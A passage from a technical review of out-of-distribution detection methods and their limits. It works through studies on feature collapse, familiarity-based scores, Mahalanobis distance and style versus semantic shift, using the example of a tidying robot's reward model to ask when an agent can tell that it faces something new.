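Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, extended the argument to training with labels. They split the input into domain features x_d, which determine what general kind of image it is, such as an X-ray or a satellite photograph, and class features x_y, which determine its label within that domain. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing this doesn't help the network tell one disease from another. By the same reasoning as before, the features z with the lowest loss satisfy I(x_d; z) = 0, meaning they contain no information about the domain features. A network trained this way might classify Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignore that he is purple.

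The proof assumes that the domain and class features are independent, that all the training images come from one domain, and that training reaches the smallest set of features sufficient for the labels. For cases where some domain information survives, Yang and colleagues again rely on Fano's inequality. They also use it in reverse to show that if a detector separates X-rays from other images with few errors, the features must hold enough information about the domain to do so. A detector that separates them badly may lack that information or may be using it badly.

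They tested 11 datasets that each cover one domain, such as butterflies, kidney tissue or yoga poses. For each dataset, they held out a random third of the classes and trained on the rest, repeating this with five different splits. The detectors had to flag as out-of-distribution both the held-out classes and images from other domains, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays. Yang and colleagues measured FPR@95 as OpenOOD does, as the share of in-distribution images flagged.

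Their most informative comparison involves DINOv2, a network already trained on a wide variety of images. They measured how well it detected OOD images before and after training it further on each dataset. These averages cover ten datasets and exclude a set of rock photographs, where outliers such as a marble countertop distorted the results.

| Features | Score | ID images flagged to catch 95% of new classes | ID images flagged to catch 95% of other domains |
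|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 before further training | Distance to nearest training features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 after further training | Distance to nearest training features | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| DINOv2 after further training | Mahalanobis distance | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| DINOv2 after further training | MSP | 65.4% | 43.0% |

The first two rows use the same network design and the same kind of score. Further training made the features better at separating new classes from old ones but much worse at separating satellite photographs from handwritten digits. This matches the theory's prediction for a network that loses domain information as it learns to separate classes. New classes were still much harder to detect than other domains.

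### How much do real networks discard?

The third and fourth rows show that the collapse was incomplete. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the training features, scaled by how much the training features vary in each direction. It produced far fewer false alarms than MSP from the same network. The gap was even wider in a ResNet50 trained on images of kidney tissue. At the thresholds that caught 95% of the images from other domains, MSP wrongly flagged 76.6% of the tissue images, while Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 3.8%. No score based on the features could have separated the domains this well if the features held no domain information.

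A ResNet50 trained on photographs of food may have lost more information. Yang and colleagues tried six standard scores on its features, and the best flagged 52.1% of the food photographs. DINOv2 without further training flagged 0.6%. But the two networks differ in design and used different image sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

The abstract of *Domain Feature Collapse* also overstates one result. It gives an FPR@95 of 53% for a network trained on medical images when the OOD images are handwritten digits. The detailed results give 38.2% for digits, and 53% is the average over eight sets of images from other domains.

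The theorems depend on the bottleneck loss, which penalises every bit of information the features hold about the input. Ordinary training penalises wrong predictions and usually has no such penalty on information. Yang and colleagues treat the usual loss as a variation of the bottleneck loss, but they accept that full compression may not occur, for example when a network is very large and its training does little to keep it simple. They also acknowledge they did not measure I(x_d; z).

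The argument has another gap, because mutual information is an average over a distribution of inputs. If the training data contain nothing purple, its value on those data does not determine how the network responds to purple. The theorem explains why training does not push the network to detect purple, but a feature that happens to respond to it could survive. The evidence therefore supports a partial loss of information, which varies in size between datasets. None of these experiments tested a reward model.

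### Absent familiar features and new ones

Detectors can still work when a network has no features for new things. In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain this. They studied detectors that flag an image when its largest logit is low, and argued that these succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

A logit is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the robot's network has ten features that respond to parts of a loose sheet, such as its corners and creases. Each feature is 1 when its part is visible and 0 otherwise, and each has a weight of 1. A crumpled draft shows all ten parts, so its logit is 10. A stapler shows only two, so its logit is 2, and a detector that flags logits below 8 will flag it, even though no feature responds to staplers. The contract shows all ten parts and also has a signature, but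 no feature responds to signatures, so its logit is 10 and the detector doesn't flag it.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features had a value above 1. Images of the six known classes had about 10 such features on average, and images of the other four had about 6. This fits with Kang and colleagues' finding that signals from unfamiliar inputs shrink as they pass through a network.

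In a second experiment, they trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and tested it on 857 images of seven other kinds, including cats and sofas. To find which features responded to the object rather than the background, they blurred the objects in familiar images and recorded which features changed. They then examined the new image whose highest logit was the lowest. These features had lowered that logit by about 7.5 points compared with a typical familiar image. About 6.2 of those points came from features that normally respond to a familiar object and raise its logit.

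Across all 857 images, the same group of features accounted for nearly all the variation in the detector's score. These features contributed even more in the new images that the detector scored as most familiar than in a typical image of a known class. The blurring left the outlines of objects intact, so the experiment could miss features that respond to outlines. The experiment also covered only the largest logit, though *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) counts MSP as a familiarity score too.

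The hypothesis predicts two opposite errors. If something hides part of a familiar object, the logit falls and the detector raises a false alarm. If a familiar object and a new one appear in the same picture, the familiar object keeps the logit high and the detector misses the new one. The tidying robot might ask about a crumpled draft because a folder hides four of its ten parts, and then shred the contract without asking.

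A new object can also have familiar features of its own. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, give the example of a detector that should treat rockets as normal and flag everything else. It misses aeroplanes because the network gives them features close to those of rockets. They distinguish two causes of such misses. A network may generalise too widely and give similar features to different things, or it may lack useful features for whatever makes the object new. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, uses the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to mistake new categories for very similar familiar ones with high confidence.

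### When training omits what matters for reward

A reward model can lose a property in the same way if the property was constant in training or never affected people's choices. The Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Let s be 1 if an outcome destroys a signed sheet and 0 otherwise, and suppose the predicted reward contains the term v × s, where v is a weight that training can adjust. When a person prefers outcome A to outcome B, training changes v by an amount proportional to

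(1 − P(A preferred to B)) × (s(A) − s(B))

If nobody signed any sheets in the training offices, s is 0 for every outcome, so the difference in s is always zero and the comparisons never change v. Instead, v keeps its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, a common technique that steadily reduces weights. The model has therefore not learned that signatures matter, and it may respond to one arbitrarily or not at all.

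Now suppose some of the drafts had practice signatures, and people preferred to have these drafts shredded just as often as the unsigned ones. The difference s(A) − s(B) is no longer always zero, so any nonzero value of v makes the predictions worse. Training then pushes v towards zero, and the model learns to ignore signatures. If the next office uses signatures only on contracts, they will matter for the first time, even though they are already familiar to the model.

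A reward model built on a general-purpose network may start with features that respond to signatures. The DINOv2 results suggest that further training could weaken these features, since the model doesn't need them to fit the comparisons. This is an inference from image classifiers, and some of the features might survive, as some domain information did in the kidney-tissue network. Features can also survive if the property they respond to accompanied something that affected people's choices. For example, all the signed sheets in training might have been in folders that people wanted the robot to leave alone.

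## What does an out-of-distribution score measure?

Even if a network has a feature that responds to signatures, the detector may not use it well. Most detectors compute a single score from a trained network's logits or features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither kind of score measures whether an input came from a different distribution than the training data, which is what a detector should find out. Logit-based scores measure how unsure the network is about which label to choose. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Both miss a new object if it gets a confident label and its features are close to those of the training data, which can happen.

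### Scores computed from logits

The best-known logit-based score is MSP, the probability of the top class. If a network gives K classes the logits f₁ to f_K, the corresponding OOD score is

1 − MSP = 1 − max_k [e^(f_k) / Σ_j e^(f_j)]

The energy score, which dates from 2020, uses the sum on its own:

energy = −log Σ_j e^(f_j)

A high value of either score counts as a sign of an OOD input. Suppose a network gives a crumpled draft a logit of 10 for "paper" and 7 for "envelope", and gives a stapler logits of 2 and −1. The gap between the logits is 3 for both objects, so both have an MSP of 0.95. Their energies differ, at about −10 for the draft and −2 for the stapler, so an energy threshold can separate them. But the energy is usually close to the negative of the largest logit, so it misses the contract for the reason Dietterich and Guyer described.

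MSP has a direct counterpart in a reward model because the Bradley-Terry formula acts as a two-class classifier. In that classifier, 1 − MSP is the predicted chance that a person prefers the option with the lower reward. For the contract, that chance was 0.000045. Energy is harder to apply to a reward model, because a low reward means a bad outcome rather than an unfamiliar one.

### Familiar but ambiguous, new but easy to label

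Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty from OOD uncertainty, much as Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from novelty. Logit-based scores measure label uncertainty, but people use them to measure OOD uncertainty. As a result, detectors flag in-distribution inputs whose labels are ambiguous and miss OOD inputs that the model labels confidently.

A detector can flag familiar inputs because they are ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Networks trained on ImageNet were much less certain about these photographs than about others from the same distribution. Li and colleagues then tested whether logit-based scores could separate the ambiguous photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures of things outside ImageNet's thousand training categories. The AUROC was only about 0.6.

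A detector can also accept new inputs because the network labels them confidently. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It classified dogs as trucks, almost as confidently as it classified real trucks. Larger networks trained on ImageNet were about as confident as usual when shown pictures of striped textures, so every logit-based score performed at about chance.

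To see how common such misses are, Li and colleagues tested four logit-based scores on 14 networks trained on ImageNet or adapted to it. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, from a collection of textures, and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, MSP also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. The averages for energy, the largest logit and entropy (a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities) were all above 60%. Individual results ranged from 31% to 86%, so the average depends heavily on the choice of networks and OOD images.

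They found high rates in language too. They used BART, a language model trained on the MultiNLI dataset to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on MultiNLI. The four scores classified between 95.0% and 95.7% of pairs from another dataset, SNLI, as in-distribution, which is no better than chance. For QNLI, which is adapted from a question-answering dataset, the detailed results give between 82.6% and 88.4%, but the main text gives a figure above 92%.

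It isn't clear that accepting SNLI is an error. SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, and the main difference is that its sentences come from image captions. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports a similar test with RoBERTa, another language model. After training on MultiNLI, RoBERTa was 80.4% accurate on SNLI, compared with 84.8% on MultiNLI itself. MSP separated the two datasets with an AUROC of only 0.561, while a simple classifier that had seen examples of both and used only the words in each pair reached 0.997. The wording clearly differed, but RoBERTa could still do most of the task. Like the new carpet, this change doesn't seem to justify asking a person about every pair. Accepting QNLI is more clearly an error, because each pair is a question and a sentence that may answer it, and the three labels don't describe that relation.

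### Scores computed from features

The usual feature-based score is Mahalanobis distance. A detector first computes the average features μ_c of each training class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. For a new input with features z, the squared distance to the nearest class is

M² = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

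Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, rewrite this as a sum over directions in which the features vary independently. If d_i is the difference from the class average in direction i, and σ_i² is the training variance in that direction, then

M² = Σ_i d_i² / σ_i²

The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences in directions where the training data already vary a lot. It works best when each class forms a bell-shaped cluster and all the clusters have the same shape. Real features often break this assumption. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the overall size of the features varies strongly within and between classes, which makes the distance less reliable.

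The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters. It is the distance from z to the k-th closest training example:

D_k = ‖z − z₍k₎‖

Both scores rely on OOD features lying far from training features. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that the features of near-OOD inputs often don't. They also found that a few training images have extreme features, which can lie closer to those of near-OOD images than to those of typical ID images, so a new object can score as familiar.

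Feature-based scores do better than logit-based ones in some comparisons. Janiak and colleagues tested 12 networks trained on ImageNet against five OOD datasets. The average FPR@95 was 52.7% for MSP, 40.1% for nearest neighbour and 37.2% for Mahalanobis distance. No method was best for every network.

### A real difference can give a small distance

Suppose the robot's network has a feature for the amount of handwriting on a sheet and another for the tint of the paper. Some drafts are covered in notes and others have none, so handwriting has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. The office always buys the same white paper, so tint has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Both features follow a bell curve and vary independently.

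A signed contract has a handwriting value of 18 and the usual tint, so its Mahalanobis distance is (18 − 10) / 5 = 1.6. An ordinary draft on slightly cream paper has average handwriting and a tint of 1, so its distance is 1 / 0.25 = 4. A threshold that accepts 95% of drafts is at about 2.45, so the robot asks about the cream draft and shreds the contract. It does this even though the contract is 8 units from the average draft and the cream draft is only 1 unit from it. About 28% of ordinary drafts have a larger distance than the contract.

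Someone who knew what contracts looked like could do much better with the same two features. If contracts always have a handwriting value between 17 and 19, they could flag every sheet above 17. The next table compares three rules, each set to catch every contract.

| Rule | Ordinary drafts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance above 1.4 | 38% |
| Plain distance above 7 | 16% |
| Handwriting above 17 | 8% |

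Plain distance does better than Mahalanobis distance here because it doesn't shrink the difference in handwriting. It still flags sheets with unusually little handwriting, since you can't tell from the training data which end of the scale matters. The nearest-neighbour score would probably miss the contract too, because about 450 of 10,000 training drafts would have a handwriting value between 17 and 19.

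### How much error comes from irrelevant features?

In this example, the features contain the useful information, but the score gives it too little weight. Li and colleagues measured how much of the error of Mahalanobis distance comes from this problem. Using four networks trained on ImageNet, they split the difference between a detector's AUROC and 1 into three parts.

1. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on new images from both groups. Whatever this reference classifier still got wrong, they attributed to indistinguishable features.
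2. They looked for the directions in which the ID and OOD images together varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. The gain over using all directions is the error from irrelevant features.
3. They put the remaining error in a category for other causes.

If the reference classifier had an AUROC of 0.92, Mahalanobis distance with selected directions 0.87, and ordinary Mahalanobis distance 0.76, the three parts would be 0.08 (1 − 0.92), 0.11 (0.87 − 0.76) and 0.05 (0.92 − 0.87). In the actual tests, selecting directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers tested, irrelevant features explained almost all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the reference classifier.

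However, this gain isn't available to a detector in use, because selecting the directions requires OOD images. The selection also doesn't transfer to other kinds of OOD images. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD made Mahalanobis distance better at detecting ImageNet-OOD but much worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs. A developer who tuned the robot's detector on staplers might therefore make it worse at detecting contracts.

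A separate problem arises when a network learns indistinguishable features for two things because its training didn't require telling them apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified about 95% of test images correctly. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Their measurements don't justify calling such errors irreducible, as the paper does, because the reference classifier was linear and a more flexible one might find differences it missed.

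Evidence is mixed on which directions usually contain the useful information. Using features from one ImageNet network, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions equally, and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved, as in the contract example. But in the microscope images studied in *MaRS* (2026), OOD differences stood out more in low-variance directions, which Mahalanobis distance weights more heavily. Janiak and colleagues also found a vision transformer whose best detection came mostly from low-variance directions. Neither equal weighting nor Mahalanobis weighting is right in general, and you can't tell from the training data alone which will suit the next novel input.

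### Signals that only a supervised reader finds

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a similar gap in documents and text as well as images. The detector it tests switches off parts of a transformer in 25 combinations and records the effects as 77 numbers. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of those numbers from the training data. Balachandran compared this detector with a supervised reader, a linear classifier trained on labelled in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

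A leak in the benchmark made one early result misleadingly poor. On a set of scanned documents with memos as the OOD class, the detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance, while the supervised reader scored 1.000. The network had learned to classify memos during training, and the data used to fit the detector also contained memos. When Balachandran removed memos from both datasets and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911.

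The leak does not seem to be widespread. It apparently arose in Balachandran's own earlier audit, and the team that developed the original method had held out their OOD class correctly. Balachandran built a test for such leaks, which flags cases where a supervised reader is nearly perfect but unsupervised detection is poor. It caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised 1 false alarm in 32 clean cases. Among 24 standard pairs of image datasets, it flagged only one, which is hard to separate for other reasons.

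In the leaked benchmark, the detector correctly scored the memos as familiar, and their "OOD" label was wrong. A detector fitted to drafts with practice signatures would also correctly score a signed contract as familiar.

After correcting the leak, Balachandran tested 19 clean cases. The supervised reader had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. The best unsupervised detectors usually scored lower, by 0.02 to 0.10 in most near-OOD cases. The largest gap was 0.287, for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the reader scored 0.882 and the best detector 0.595. In one case a detector did slightly better than the reader. "Not detectable" in the title therefore overstates the result, since detectors found most of the signals, though less reliably than a reader with labelled examples.

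Balachandran's explanation matches the handwriting example. In four cases examined in detail, 86% to 94% of the difference between ID and OOD inputs lay in the tenth of directions with the highest variance. Mahalanobis distance gave 9% to 27% of its weight to the tenth with the lowest variance, which held at most 0.5% of the difference. Moving from Mahalanobis distance towards plain distance improved detection in four of six tests and worsened it in two. Balachandran also withdrew an earlier claim that the gap grows as OOD inputs get closer to the training data. That analysis used a detector's score to measure closeness, so the correlation was circular, and it disappeared with an independent measure.

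### What an ideal OOD score leaves out

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe the best possible OOD score. It is the likelihood ratio

S(x) = p_ood(x) / p_id(x)

Here p_ood(x) is how common the input is in the new distribution, and p_id(x) is how common it was in training. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no score catches more OOD inputs than their ratio does at the same rate of false alarms. Developers can't normally compute this ratio because they don't know in advance what the new distribution will be. The reference classifier and the supervised reader did well because they had examples from the new distribution.

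Even the ideal score isn't enough for the robot to decide when to ask, because the formula doesn't include how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose patterned carpet is 1,000 times as common in the new office as in the training offices, and signed sheets are twice as common. Some signed sheets appeared in training as drafts with practice signatures. The ideal score is 1,000 for the carpet and 2 for a signed sheet, whether shredding the sheet wastes one minute or 10,000.

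An OOD score also doesn't show what kind of novelty caused it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores that several detectors gave to different kinds of OOD images, including handwritten digits, butterflies and altered versions of the training images. Most of the scores were clearly different from those of ordinary images, but the scores for different kinds of OOD images overlapped heavily. A robot that gets a high score can't tell from the number alone whether the cause is a new carpet or smoke.

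Paplhám and colleagues propose judging uncertainty estimates by regret, the extra loss from using the model's prediction instead of the best possible one. This is closer to what an agent needs when it decides whether to ask. They tested 14 methods on images that many people had labelled, and ranking the methods by regret gave a largely different order from ranking them by OOD detection. Some methods were near the top of one ranking and near the bottom of another. Developers who choose a query trigger by its score on an OOD benchmark may therefore choose the wrong one. But these tests measured regret on familiar kinds of images, so they don't show which method would be best for a new kind of object. An agent in use also can't observe its true regret, so it has to estimate it. An estimate based on the reward model would again be close to zero for the contract.

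## Are changes of appearance easier to detect than changes of meaning?

A detector that reacts to new carpets can still be useful to the tidying robot, as long as it reacts more strongly to contracts. If the carpet gets the higher score, any threshold low enough to flag the contract also flags the carpet, so the robot can't ask about the contract without also asking needlessly about the carpet. Researchers have compared changes of appearance with changes of meaning in image classifiers. The results depend on how far the appearance changes, which layers the detector uses and what the classifier's task is.

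### A test set that changes only the meaning

Most test sets change appearance and meaning at once. If the OOD photographs come from a different collection than the training photographs, they show new kinds of objects, but they also differ in how people took and selected them. A detector may be reacting to the second difference. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) reduces this difference by taking 31,807 images of 637 new classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that also supplied ImageNet's usual thousand classes.

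Yang and colleagues spent most of their effort deciding which classes were really new. They removed every class that contained a known class or belonged to one, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with "ice cream". They removed all living things because ImageNet's category tree has gaps (it doesn't record that cattle are herbivores). They also removed classes that a network could reasonably treat as familiar. For example, a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so it is unclear whether a cat is new. Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye, rejecting cases such as violas, which are almost indistinguishable from violins. They spent six more hours removing mislabelled images.

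One study tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For changes of appearance, it used three existing datasets of known classes: ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur and noise; ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and toys; and ImageNet-Sketch.

### Matched distances, an ostrich and untrained networks

Sketches might get high scores only because they differ more from the training images than new objects do. To control for this, Yang and colleagues used the features of a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, to measure each test image's distance from the closest ImageNet image. They then divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance. At similar distances, three newer detectors were clearly better at flagging the artistic renditions than the new classes.

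They also fitted a straight line to AUROC against distance for each dataset. For the energy score, the line starts at about 0.86 for renditions and 0.77 for new classes, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. For MSP, the oldest detector, the intervals overlap, so this test doesn't show a clear difference. The comparison also relies on distances measured by the separate network. If that network gives too little weight to changes of style, a cartoon and a photograph at the same measured distance don't look equally different.

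Yang and colleagues tested the effect of zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich. Before the zoom, a network classified the ostrich correctly with almost 100% confidence, and three newer detectors (the energy score, ViM and ReAct) rated the picture as more familiar than 99% of the new objects in ImageNet-OOD. After the zoom, the network still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, which was higher than its confidence on 95.3% of the new objects. But the energy score now rated the picture as more familiar than only 83.7% of them, and ViM and ReAct rated it as more familiar than only about 61%.

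They also ran detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so a detector should do no better than chance, an AUROC of about 0.5. This held for the new classes, but the detectors flagged heavily blurred images as OOD and accepted noisy ones as ID, so some sensitivity to appearance exists before training. Training can reverse this bias. Detectors tended to rate artistic renditions as familiar when run on the untrained networks but as unfamiliar when run on the trained ones.

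### Sketches of known things against photographs of new ones

The main experiment compared objects from known classes, shown with a changed appearance, to objects from new classes. A good detector of new classes should give the new object the higher OOD score. The table gives the average AUROC over the 13 networks, and a value below 0.5 means that the known object usually got the higher score.

| Detector | Corrupted known classes vs new classes | Artistic renditions vs new classes | Sketches vs new classes | Ordinary ImageNet photographs vs new classes |
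|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.410 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 | 0.799 |
| Max-cosine | 0.554 | 0.363 | 0.380 | 0.807 |
| ASH-B | 0.515 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.795 |
| ViM | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 | 0.798 |
| ReAct | 0.414 | 0.350 | 0.369 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 | 0.648 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 | 0.593 |

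Every detector was below 0.5 for renditions and sketches. With the nearest-neighbour score, a sketch of a known object ranked as stranger than a photograph of a new object in about 74% of pairs. With MSP the figure was about 54%, so the bias was small. For corruptions, five detectors were slightly above 0.5 and four were below it.

In the last column, nearest neighbour and Mahalanobis distance were poor at detecting new classes even against ordinary photographs, so their low values in the other columns reflect weak detection of meaning as well as a strong reaction to style. The last column also shows that the newer detectors add little when appearance is held nearly constant. The best of them, max-cosine, which uses the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, beats MSP by only 0.009.

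The newer detectors had done better than MSP on an earlier test set, OpenImage-O, whose photographs come from a different source. ASH-B beat MSP by 0.055 on that set, and ViM beat it by 0.043. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM only equalled MSP and ASH-B was slightly worse. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which these detectors differed most from MSP and found that ViM tended to flag pictures that resembled textures, while ASH-B tended to flag pictures containing text. The two test sets also contain different classes, so appearance may not account for the whole drop. But a detector with ViM's tendency would be a bad choice for a robot that often sees patterned carpets.

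A detector is sometimes right to give a sketch a high score, because a network trained on photographs will misclassify many sketches and need help with them. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, but now a detector had to accept only the images that the network classified correctly, and flag both the new classes and the misclassified sketches. MSP's AUROC rose from 0.464 to 0.768, so much of its apparent bias came from sketches that the network got wrong. Nearest neighbour reached only 0.472, still slightly worse than chance.

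Even MSP raised many false alarms on images the network had classified correctly. At a threshold that flagged 75% of the images from new classes, it also flagged 18% of the correctly classified images that were ordinary photographs, 42% of those that were renditions and 54% of those that were corrupted. For ViM the figures were 22%, 69% and 85%. A robot with such a detector would ask far more often after a change of lighting or décor, including about things it already handled correctly.

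The newer detectors' small gains may also be of little use to an agent. The largest logit was slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes because it gave lower OOD scores to ordinary photographs that the network had misclassified. It was no better at separating new classes from photographs the network had classified correctly. An agent that wants to ask questions when it is likely to be wrong would do better if the misclassified photographs kept their high OOD scores.

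### How a benchmark can reward attention to style

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows how much a test set can hide this problem. It describes a small network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with letters in various typefaces as the new classes. MSP had an AUROC of 0.888. House numbers and postal digits also show the digits 0 to 9, so they count as ID too. Adding them to the ID images lowered the AUROC to 0.325.

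The added digits made up about 78% of the ID images. If the network was the same in both tests, the AUROC for the added digits alone against the letters must have been about 0.17, so a letter was scored as more familiar than a house number or postal digit in about 83% of pairs. A network that has seen only MNIST probably misclassifies many house numbers, so some of the added digits' high novelty scores were justified.

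Yang and colleagues also built a score from the means and standard deviations of the features in the network's first layer. These statistics capture an image's style and carry little information about which character it shows. On the original test, without the added digits, this score had an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every set of OOD images. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly on a widely used test without distinguishing a 3 from a B.

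Their proposed detector subtracts the style. It estimates how common an image's late features are in the training data and how common its first-layer style is, then computes

log p(late features) − log p(style)

A low result means the image is unusual in ways its style doesn't explain. If meaning and style vary independently, and the late features contain both, the subtraction leaves only the part due to meaning. This raised the AUROC for letters from 0.325 to 0.967 with the extra digits included. But style can be useful evidence, and discarding it can make detection worse. With a chest X-ray classifier, the same detector scored 0.525 on CIFAR-10 images, which is close to chance.

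Detection performance fell less for a network trained on CIFAR-10. When corrupted and differently photographed versions of the ten classes counted as ID, MSP still distinguished them from the new classes in CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.702. Yang and colleagues suggest that complex photographs make a network learn more about meaning than simple digits do.

### When a larger change of meaning does raise the score

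*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict the ImageNet-OOD results. It compares the question "is this image OOD?" to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains you can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. It replaces the yes-or-no label with two measured distances, one for meaning and one for appearance.

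To measure the two kinds of shift, Long and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. They wrote pairs of captions that differed only in the object or only in the style, and used them to train a transformation that puts object information into one half of CLIP's features and style information into the other. The same transformation works on pictures because CLIP represents pictures and captions in a shared space. To check the separation, they used CLIP to classify ImageNet images. It classified 67.5% correctly using only the object half, 7.3% using only the style half, and 70.1% using all its features. They then sorted 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each kind of shift and ran eight detectors on one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

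For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest change of meaning to the largest, though GradNorm and RankFeat hardly responded to meaning. MSP gained 5.6 points per level and nearest neighbour 6.6. Larger changes of appearance had less effect and usually made detection worse, by about 2 points per level for MSP and nearest neighbour. Long and colleagues suggest that an unusual style interferes with the features that would otherwise show that the object is new.

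These results are compatible with ImageNet-OOD because the two studies make different comparisons. Long and colleagues compare OOD images with one another to find what makes some easier to detect. In their table, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compare a new object with a known object in a new style. Suppose a detector's score is 4 × (change of meaning) + 2 × (change of appearance). Among photographs of new objects, meaning might vary from 1 to 8 and appearance only from 0 to 2. Meaning then moves the score by up to 28 points and appearance by up to 4, so the detector seems to respond mainly to meaning. But a sketch of a known object, with 0 for meaning and 15 for appearance, scores 30, which is higher than any of those photographs with a meaning change of 6 or less.

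Long and colleagues note that ImageNet-21K has a narrow range of styles, so they generated a second set of images in 51 styles, including stained glass and paper cut-outs. Most detectors got better at flagging these images as the change of style grew. For Mahalanobis distance, one more level of style added 2.9 points of AUROC and one more level of meaning added 2.7. For MSP the gains were 0.2 and 2.3, so meaning mattered much more. A level of style and a level of meaning aren't the same size, so these figures are best for comparing detectors. The contrast between MSP and Mahalanobis distance agrees with ImageNet-OOD, where distance-based detectors also reacted more strongly to style.

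Wang and colleagues found another mixed pattern when they tested appearance and meaning separately on a ResNet-50. The energy score detected artistic renditions with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.798 for an easier set of new classes and 0.750 for a harder set. Corrupted images were harder to detect than either set of new classes, at 0.681. In a separate test on birds, known species pasted onto new backgrounds were harder to detect than the easier set of new species. Averaged over all their tests, changes of appearance were slightly harder to detect than changes of meaning. Appearance is too broad a category for a general rule because it includes both faint blurs and cartoons.

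### Early layers, scanners and smoke

Wang and colleagues also measured the strongest response at four depths of a smaller network. New classes from the same dataset as the training images produced nearly the same responses as familiar classes in early layers and different responses only in later layers. Images of house numbers produced markedly different responses in early layers, but the difference was smaller in later ones. A change of appearance may therefore be easy to detect in early layers but hard by the end of the network.

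In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 detectors on classifiers for microscope images of tissue, video frames from gallbladder surgery and brain scans. The detector that did best on average measured Mahalanobis distance at many layers, while the standard version uses only the last features before the output. The table compares both versions with MSP by AUROC.

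| Change | Mahalanobis, many layers | Mahalanobis, last features | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue: different scanner | 0.992 | 0.586 | 0.534 |
| Tissue: different cell types, mostly with other changes | 0.918 | 0.632 | 0.559 |
| Surgery: smoke | 0.651 | 0.560 | 0.320 |
| Surgery: different instruments, with other changes | 0.971 | 0.765 | 0.502 |

On tissue images, the many-layer detector was almost perfect both when only the scanner changed and when the cell type, species, scanner and institution all changed. It did much worse on a set from the original scanner and institution, where the main change was the cell type. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that the detector depends heavily on changes of appearance. Its overall results may also overstate its performance, because the method weights each layer using examples that include OOD images.

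The other two detectors barely reacted to the new scanner. This fits with domain feature collapse, in which a network loses information about an image's general kind. Any detector that uses only late features can then miss a large change of appearance, even when the change is obvious in an early layer.

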